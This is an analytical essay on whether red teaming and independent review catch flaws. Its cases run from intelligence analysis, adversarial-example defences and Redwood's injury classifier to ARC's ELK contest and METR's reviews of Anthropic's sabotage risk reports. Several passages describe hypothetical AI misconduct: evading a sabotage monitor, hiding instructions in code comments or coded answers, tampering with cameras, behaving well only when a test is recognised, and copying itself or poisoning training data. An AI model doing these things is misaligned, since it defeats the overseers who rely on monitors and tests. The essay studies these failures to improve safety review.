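Artner and colleagues judged that intelligence papers using structured analytic techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than papers that didn't. This is some evidence that the techniques help analysts notice more possibilities, but analysts may have chosen them for questions that already had several plausible answers. Artner and colleagues didn't check which papers turned out to be accurate, and they report that the agencies' own quality reviews don't assess accuracy either.

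Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and found that one in three never used the techniques. Analysts often say that the techniques take too long, but in the survey those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Analysts who had training or who thought the techniques valuable were more likely to use them.

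Coulthart also reviewed the research on twelve techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for brainstorming, devil's advocacy and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). A 2023 review of the same three again found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but none for ACH. Its evidence for devil's advocacy included the work of Schwenk and Cosier and of Waddell and colleagues, so the review does not independently confirm the experiments described earlier.

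### A popular method that didn't help

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative scores and picks the explanation with the least evidence against it.

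This rule can favour an explanation that almost nothing supports. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one explanation scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, and a rival scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours the rival because −1 is better than −2.

To test ACH, researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use it or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities, which were 46 per cent for the most likely tribe and 31 per cent for the next most likely.

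Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the same analysts' written notes. The main results of the two papers were:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
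| Correlation between analysts' ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have produced an average error of 0.33, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but even at the optimistic end of the margin of error, ACH would have reduced the error by only about 0.02.

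ACH made analysts much better at recognising useful evidence, but their answers were no better, perhaps because the method has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH also reached a final conclusion inconsistent with their own analysis.

The task was artificial, and real analysts rarely know the exact probabilities. But earlier experiments give little reason to think that ACH does better elsewhere. Dhami and colleagues describe studies of 24 people, 27 people and nine groups of three, some of which lacked a proper comparison group. In the study of 24 people, ACH reduced bias only among those with no experience of analysis. Mandel and colleagues therefore reject Coulthart's favourable verdict on the method.

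A simple calculation improved accuracy more than the technique did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged all 50 analysts' answers, which cut the error by 61 per cent. Much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme numbers, since averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount.

### No controlled trial of red teaming

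No well-known study has randomly assigned plans to either a red team or an ordinary review and compared how many real flaws each found. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on devil's advocacy, which leave out much of what defines a red team.

The lack of a trial matters less when a red team attacks a real system, because showing that a mock bomb got through a checkpoint doesn't require a comparison group. A trial could still show whether outside attackers find more than the system's own staff would with the same time and money. For red teams that only argue, it isn't even known whether they make assessments more accurate.

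## What happened when AI safety proposals were opened to attack?

In two studies, researchers attacked 22 published defences, nearly all for image-recognition programs, and got past 20 of them, at least partly. Most of the defences' authors had already tried to break their own work. Critics have also reported flaws in many proposals for AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can run the systems to check whether the flaws are real.

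### Defences that had passed their authors' tests

An attacker can often make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defences against this attack, usually with a figure for how many altered pictures the defended classifier still labels correctly. These defences are easy to check because anyone who can push accuracy well below the published figure has found a flaw.

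Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences were supposed to hold up even if the attacker knew exactly how they worked. Six failed completely and one failed partly. The figures for four of them show the size of the drop:

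| Defence | Altered pictures labelled correctly, according to the defence's authors | Under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the colours differently and train on altered pictures | 80% | 30% |
| Transform the picture, for example by rebuilding it from patches of other pictures | Over 60% | 0% |
| "Purify" the picture with a second model | 46% | 9% |
| Resize and pad the picture at random | 33% | 0% |

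The colour encoding paper contained a warning sign that went unrecognised. The classifier still labelled 80 per cent of the pictures correctly under an attack with full access to it, but only 67 per cent when the pictures were designed to fool a different classifier. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so the full-access attack must have been too weak.

Both teams whose defences held up had tested them properly. One had already run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting a weak attack. The other had used a strong attack and so claimed an accuracy of only 16 per cent.

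Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did a similar study two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, when researchers had become more careful. In 2017, almost no researchers tested their defences against attacks designed to beat them. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences, one of them for speech recognition, and got past every one. Most gave no protection, although one defence's accuracy under attack fell only from 55 per cent to 37 per cent. The teams behind twelve of the defences confirmed the results, and the other team did not reply.

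Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, all thirteen would fail about 5 per cent of the time if one defence in five were sound. But the results leave little doubt that authors' own tests were a poor guide to whether these defences worked.

Peer review was a poor guide too. Expert reviewers at leading conferences had accepted all 22 papers, even though many of the papers' security claims were false. Reviewers also judge whether an idea is new and interesting, and they have far less time than someone writing a whole paper about attacks.

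### Why the authors' attacks were too weak

The researchers who proposed the defenses had the technical means to break them. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones those researchers had tried.

Some authors had tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, but hadn't adapted the attack to their own defence. Others had chosen the wrong score for the attack to raise. These attacks change a picture step by step to raise a score, which is useless if a higher score doesn't bring the classifier closer to a mistake. One team had combined four goals in a single score. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one goal would dominate the other three, and when they read the team's code they found that the code also left out a standard step. They had found the likely weakness by reading and reasoning, but they needed their own attack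 to prove it. That attack reduced accuracy to zero on one set of pictures and below 1 per cent on another.

Authors also dismissed stronger attacks without trying them. The team whose defence resized pictures at random wrote that one such attack would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out, and accuracy fell from 33 per cent to zero.

Motivation probably also mattered, although neither study measured it. Breaking a defence gives outsiders a result to publish but may leave its authors without one.

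By 2020, nearly everyone attacked their own defences, but often badly. The UK Ministry of Defence's warning that devil's advocacy can become a formality seems to apply here. Tramèr and colleagues urged researchers not to turn the successful attacks into a standard test, because someone can always build a weak defence that resists a particular attack.

The company with the coding model has made a similar mistake. It tested its monitor on a fixed set of 100 sabotage attempts, written by employees who may have wanted the monitor to pass. It would learn more by paying outsiders to beat the monitor, telling them exactly how it works and letting them change tactics after each failure. If they all failed, the company would have better evidence that the monitor works, though not proof.

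Researchers who tested defences for language models in 2025 also found that most failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a system that would almost never fail, then kept attacking it after announcing the results. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model to continue stories and a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. The stories were a harmless stand-in for situations where a single failure could be catastrophic.

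The team used adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that fool a model and the developers then train the model on them. Contractors, helped by software that suggested words to change, rewrote passages until the classifier missed an injury. The team wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never let through a passage describing an injury.

In early results, the share of continuations containing an injury fell from about 2.4 per cent to a few thousandths of one per cent when the team set the classifier to reject anything even slightly suspicious. A team member guessed that someone working without the software would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

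After the paper came out, another team member spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.1 per cent, low enough for the passage to get through.

The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the contractors' examples. With an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent, it labelled more than 99 per cent of a separate set of rewritten passages as harmless, although people had judged 79 per cent of the rewritten passages in its training data to contain an injury. Adversarial training also had not reduced failures on randomly chosen stories. The low failure rate presumably came from the strict cut-off.

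A reader found a different problem just by thinking about the team's choice of comparison. The team had said that contractors using the software could find a failure every 13 minutes, about a thousand times more cheaply than by checking random continuations. The reader objected that contractors without the software would also do much better than random checking. The team agreed and reported that, in a direct comparison, the software made contractors only about twice as fast, although team members thought it helped more with the worst failures.

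In a retrospective, the team said its original announcement had been too positive, and added a note to it saying so. It also described what it should have done differently:

- **Look for the worst failures.** The team had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases. One typical passage only hinted that someone's throat had been slit the day before.
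- **Retrain more often.** The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the software. Contractors could therefore reuse the same tricks, and the classifier may have learned to recognise those tricks instead of injuries.
- **Choose a task where failure takes skill.** The classifier could miss an injury simply because it didn't understand the passage. The team was more worried about an AI capable enough to hack its own data centre and feed the operators false information.

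Redwood's own mistakes could explain the poor results, so Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. It moved on to simpler tasks where it could learn faster.

The team found most of these flaws itself, which is encouraging for self-criticism. But it found them after publication, when it went back to look for the kind of failure it cared about most. The instructions had steered the contractors away from such failures, so a longer search under the same instructions might not have helped much.

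### Attacking a method on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, developed a way to attack alignment proposals when there is no working system to test. A "builder" proposes a method for training an AI, and a "breaker" describes a specific situation in which the method would fail. The builder then revises the method or shows that the situation is impossible.

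In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes how he both proposes methods and attacks them. He rejects a method if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction, or in which it can't compete with less safe methods. When he can't think of a story, he makes the method more specific, which usually makes it easier to attack. Like a premortem, this starts by assuming failure, but the critic has to describe how the failure happens and keep adding detail to see whether the story still makes sense.

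Christiano describes how failure stories led him from one method to another. He began with an AI that picks plans whose predicted results look good to people on video. In his failure story, the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras. He then considered giving people AI assistants that might help them notice such tampering, an approach that includes what he calls iterated amplification. But the AI might predict events off camera using knowledge too complex for the assistants to work out.

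Christiano's next idea was to search for a model of the world that people could understand. He imagined this failing because the AI had learned to simulate the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But he then found that a less detailed model could cause the same trouble if it was unfamiliar enough to people.

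Researchers did not always change course quickly after noticing an objection. In a comment on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled that people had raised a similar problem with iterated amplification years earlier, asking how assistants who each knew only one language could translate between two. Christiano remembered discussing the example in 2016 but had thought that some version of the method might handle it. As late as mid-2017, he considered it plausible that iterated amplification would work without many big changes.

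### One round of the game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out ARC's best-known problem. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* illustrates it with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating traps and other controls. The developers watch through cameras, but a robber or the AI might tamper with the cameras.

One model, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. Its internal calculations may reflect whether the diamond is really there. The developers want to train another model, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions truthfully. The difficulty is that they can train it only on cases where they think they know the answer, and two very different reporters could do equally well on those:

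| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates the predictor's calculations | Reporter that predicts what a viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A robber took it and faked the video | The diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The builder has to find a way of training that favours the truthful reporter. One line of attempts went like this:

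| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary, because a reporter that imitates a viewer gives the same answer in both rows above | The reporter picks at random from the situations that would fit the video, so its answers vary without being true |
| Reward answers that help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's calculations, because random answers would be hard to use | The reporter sends the other AI information in code, through its choice of words |
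| Restrict the wording and require the answers to be consistent with each other | The reporter puts the code in its answers about things the video can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |
| Ask only relevant questions | If tampering is possible, the video can't settle some relevant questions either, including whether anyone tampered with the camera |

The builder learned from each objection what to fix, and the next proposal was harder to defeat. This kind of criticism is more demanding than listing concerns. To give a counterexample, the breaker has to describe how a lying reporter would earn a high score in training, not just say that the reporter might lie.

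### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to act as builders. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that could handle every counterexample it had already published. Entrants could win without solving the problem, as long as their proposal required a new objection from ARC.

In the first round of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ELK contest, 25 people submitted 30 proposals and eight of them shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC received 197 proposals in total, according to its *ELK prize results*, and awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

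ARC was surprised by how many people had the same ideas. Sixteen of the winning individuals or teams proposed some version of a reporter that is useful to another AI. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Inviting many more people would probably not have produced proportionally more new ideas.

The same kinds of counterexample also came up repeatedly:

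- Some entrants wanted to penalise a reporter whose answers changed a lot when the predictor's calculations changed only a little. But the predictor might store facts as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.
- Some wanted to limit how much of the predictor the reporter could use. But it might take less information to work out what a viewer would believe than to work out the truth.
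- Others wanted to detect a reporter that contained a model of human beliefs. But training might produce one in which that model was too scrambled to recognise.
- Some suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, so that an honest one would need only small updates. But a predictor might begin to represent the world in a completely new way, and imitating a viewer might then be easier than learning to translate the new representation.

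The contest provides little evidence of how many real flaws this method finds. ARC supplied most of the counterexamples and decided whether they worked, and it admitted making "many fuzzy judgment calls". ARC wasn't sure that a computer could carry out the strategy in its counterexample to one proposal, which was to compress the predictor's calculations. It couldn't settle such doubts by running an attack, as Tramèr and colleagues could, because it had no predictor or reporter to run.

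Later work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is more mathematical. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes methods for estimating a neural network's average output from its internal numbers, in some cases more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs.

### Does a counterexample have to be likely?

A story about how a method could fail is not evidence that it probably will. ARC acknowledged this when it announced the contest, writing that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

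Many of ARC's counterexamples also assume that it is much simpler or faster for an AI to predict what a person would believe than to report what is true. If that assumption is wrong, they fail together. A long list of objections can therefore make a set of proposals look worse than it is.

Christiano agrees that real neural networks will be messier than the ones in his stories, but he argues that a method that fails in a simple case will probably fail in a complicated one too, since he has seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. This is reasonable but not proof, because a real network might have a helpful feature that the simple case leaves out.

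His other defence is that he wants a method that would work however neural networks turn out, and isn't trying to predict what will happen. He put the chance of finding a method that at least appears to do this at 25 to 50 per cent. Thinking of one way a method could fail is also quicker than working out how it would behave in practice. He expects experiments to reveal problems that nobody anticipated, and recommends doing them alongside the theoretical work.

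How much a counterexample matters therefore depends on what is being claimed. If the claim is that a method will work for any AI, one possible failure disproves it. If a company claims only that its monitor is safe enough for one coding model for the next six months, a possible failure is a reason to investigate. For example, someone might suggest that the coding model could hide instructions to itself in comments that the monitor ignores. The company can check whether the monitor reads comments and whether the model can use them this way. Rejecting the plan because of the suggestion alone would be a mistake, but dismissing the suggestion as far-fetched without checking would be a worse one.

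One of Christiano's readers expected the more careful AI companies to use a lower standard than his and ask only whether failure was the most likely outcome. That would be a weak standard for a catastrophic risk, because a plan with a 10 per cent chance of disaster would pass.

### Paying for criticism

ARC mainly paid people to propose methods, but an organisation can also pay them to criticise its work. In 2022, GiveWell, which recommends charities based on how much good they do per dollar, invited the public to find problems in its cost-effectiveness estimates. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000, and $500 to each of the other 39 entrants.

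A researcher identified 100 separate suggestions in the entries and set up a system for tracking what GiveWell did about each. Some were new, and others concerned problems that GiveWell already knew about but hadn't fixed. Some entrants recommended things that GiveWell was already doing, because its spreadsheets were hard to follow. These false alarms helped GiveWell see where its explanations were unclear.

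GiveWell thought one winning entry would change its estimate for a water-treatment programme by roughly 5 to 10 per cent. It expected the contest to shift some money between programmes, but probably not to add or remove any recommended charity.

GiveWell paid another $20,000 for an uninvited critique that had helped inspire the contest. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute had argued that the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms fade over time. GiveWell expected this argument to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30 per cent, and thought it would have affected decisions about $2 million to $8 million of funding. GiveWell chose this critique because it had been influential, so most uninvited criticism is probably less useful.

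In 2023 GiveWell "red teamed" its four top charities in an internal review. This was red teaming only in the broad sense, since there was no system to attack. GiveWell found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. One mistake was that it hadn't talked enough to outside experts.

Two years later, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reported what had changed. GiveWell estimated that the exercise had led it to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and had prevented about $20 million that it would have made. Its grants that year came to about $340 million. Most of the difference came from simply checking figures for disease and death against more than one source. GiveWell found that its usual source greatly underestimated malaria in Chad, and it directed more than $29 million to preventing the disease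 there.

GiveWell also scored its progress on each of the 14 problems from 0 to 10. The scores ranged from 4 to 8, so by its own account it had not completely fixed any of them.

GiveWell's own exercise is unusually good evidence that criticism was acted on, because GiveWell recorded the flaws first and later reported how they had affected its decisions. But its own staff estimated what they would have done without the exercise, and the changed grants were not necessarily better. The figures also don't show that insiders are better critics than the public, because GiveWell estimated the contest's effects soon afterwards, before deciding which suggestions to adopt, but assessed its own exercise after a full year of grants.

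## Do independent reviewers catch what the authors of a safety argument missed?

Independent reviewers have found gaps in AI companies' safety arguments, including one company's mistake about how it had trained its own model. But independence is not enough. In the best-known failure of a safety case, the independent adviser approved the work without reading it.

### The parts of a safety case and how to attack them

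A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for those claims, and arguments that connect the two. In the coding example, the company's main claim might be that sabotage by the coding model will almost never reach customers. It could support this with three smaller claims:

1. The monitor reads everything the coding model does.
2. The monitor catches nearly all sabotage.
3. Engineers remove flagged code before it reaches customers.

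The evidence for the second claim is the test in which the monitor caught 97 of 100 attempts. The argument is that if all three smaller claims are true, the main claim must be true too.

A reviewer can attack any part of the case by writing a defeater, which is a stated reason the argument might fail:

| Part under attack | Defeater | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the monitor caught 97 of 100 attempts | Employees wrote the attempts, and the coding model may use tricks they didn't think of | Have the coding model write the attempts |
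| Claim: engineers remove flagged code in time | Nobody reads alerts at weekends, but the coding model never stops working | Check how long past alerts waited |
| Argument: the three claims together make sabotage very rare | "Nearly all" is not enough if the coding model keeps trying | Find out what engineers do with the model after an alert |

Flaws in the argument are easy to overlook because every claim in it may be true. Suppose the monitor catches 97 per cent of sabotage attempts, and engineers respond to each alert by deleting the bad code and letting the model continue. After 23 attempts, the model has about an even chance of having got at least one past the monitor (1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.5). If engineers instead shut the model down at the first alert, its chance of getting anything through is 3 per cent. The safety case therefore needs a fourth claim, about what engineers do after an alert.

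In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough and colleagues (2015) proposed building confidence in a system by listing defeaters (reasons for doubt) and eliminating them one at a time. A team that lists ten and eliminates eight reports a score of eight out of ten. Readers can see which doubts remain, but the score counts a trivial doubt the same as a fatal one and leaves out any doubt nobody thought of.

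### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The danger had built up over decades as engineers modified the aircraft. The safety case mentioned the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft, but its authors rated it far too low.

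Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. At a meeting in 2004, BAE Systems presented its part of the work as finished without telling the ministry that about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified".

QinetiQ should have caught this. According to Haddon-Cave, it never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's own team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not check the work properly either. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had distracted the ministry from safety.

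Another warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted people to the danger, but nobody corrected the safety case.

A better method of criticism would not have helped, because the adviser didn't open the reports. The ministry could still say that an independent company had approved its safety case, which probably made the case look stronger than it would have with no adviser.

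### Errors in other safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three real safety cases, two about European air traffic and one about a proposed Swiss store for nuclear waste. They found faulty reasoning, such as leaving out important evidence or drawing a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. They were collecting examples to classify and did not check whether any of the errors concealed a real danger, so the errors alone don't show that any of the systems was unsafe.

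Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, pointed out how little evidence there was that safety cases make systems safer. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on whether reviewers who write defeaters find more real flaws than reviewers who only read the case.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

AI companies have only recently begun to publish documents like safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an external one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

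According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to much more information than readers of the public report. It saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deceiving people.

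Anthropic considered nine ways its Claude Opus 4 model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself outside the company. It argued that each risk was low, partly because the model was unreliable at long tasks, could not hide its reasoning during complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that all nine risks were low.

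METR's main objection was that some bad reasoning might be too simple for a model to need to write down. Models like Opus 4 write out their thoughts before answering, and Anthropic argued that a model plotting something complicated would leave signs of it there. METR replied that a model might, for example, recognise a safety test instantly, the way a person recognises a face, and behave well only because of the test. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on such tests, so the objection gave a reason to doubt an important part of it. METR still thought the danger unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models gave little reason to suspect it.

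METR also objected to some of the evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, which might be easy if the company took few precautions.

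METR's most useful discovery came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this by reading the argument more carefully, because the argument was based on a factual mistake. As in the hidden-profile experiments, someone had to draw out information the organisation already had.

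An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final 12 are new, so METR dropped more than half of the original 23. This is a rare measure of how much an AI company changes in response to review, but it overstates the change because Anthropic answered some objections in conversation instead of revising its report, and METR may have dropped others because they were false alarms.

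None of the issues changed the conclusion, which could mean either that the report was sound or that the review missed something serious. METR had hoped to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers, but it interviewed only one. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model.

### Arguments over how fast research is accelerating

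METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its case for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR, the main dispute was again over whether a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. Anthropic had accepted many of METR's smaller corrections in 2025, but the most important doubt remained five months later.

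In May 2026, METR went further and rejected part of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, although METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys badly. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of changes that Anthropic planned to make in response.

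The speed of research was also the main dispute over Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

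In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR compared this claim with the private version, where Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

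METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

In this case, the authors knew about the problem but described it only in the private version of the report. An outside reader of the public version could have examined every step of the argument without discovering how close the estimate was to the threshold.

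METR could not prove that Anthropic's public statement was false. In a companion assessment, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main measurement, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

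On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's review may have contributed to this, but Anthropic had warned investors the week before that it might soon meet the threshold.

### Critics inside the company

In January 2024, Anthropic announced an Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, to look for ways its own alignment methods and tests could fail. Hubinger wrote the internal review of the pilot report with Daniel Ziegler, the lead author of Redwood's paper on the injury classifier. Anthropic published their review, which makes it harder to ignore.

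An internal team can find things out by asking a colleague, without a confidentiality agreement or a list of approved questions. Its members may also be genuine dissenters, since people who volunteer for such a job probably have doubts. But they work for the company whose argument they are reviewing, and may share its assumptions. METR read the internal team's draft near the start of its own review, so the agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

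Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain levels of capability, and before some large internal deployments.

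These reviewers decide whether an argument is good enough, whereas Anthropic's team is supposed to look for ways to break it. Reviewers who hear only the developers' side may approve a persuasive argument that has a serious omission.

### Access, money, time and power

METR's reviews have differed greatly in how much the reviewers could see and what they could publish. For example, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release and published a summary in September 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different part of the August report, but its reviewers saw only the internal version of the report itself.

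| METR's work | What it could examine | Anthropic's control over what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers | Checked the text before publication but changed nothing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Company information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and the model itself for ten business days | Could review and edit the text |
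| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Private report, internal data and about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row shows that better access doesn't necessarily give the public better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, and METR had considered the much smaller redactions in the pilot report justified. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement on the questions where they would most like to see the evidence. The assessment does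 at least include a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Anthropic did not pay METR for the November work but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mainly to analyse data. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company could stop inviting a reviewer that embarrassed it.

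Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to Anthropic's. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with such ties might have to recuse themselves.

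The criticism of METR's independence is only partly convincing, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice in 2026 on matters Anthropic had reason to care about. The criticism that METR has too few resources is stronger, because it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its November assessment, and thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report alone is 186 pages long.

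METR also has no power to delay a release. Its review of the pilot report began on 20 August 2025, about three months after Opus 4 was released. The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models only up to a date almost four months before METR's review of it came out. By then the company had newer models, so the review could influence only later decisions. The evaluation of Mythos 5.1 took place before release, but ten business days left little time to find a problem, fix it and repeat the tests.

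Outside evaluators working inside AI companies have less power than the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared them. A bank supervisor represents an agency with legal powers, whereas an evaluator can only publish a criticism and hope that the company or the public responds.

Some of these limits have eased. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. It also set out criteria for evaluators, who should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators would work at Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings,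 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

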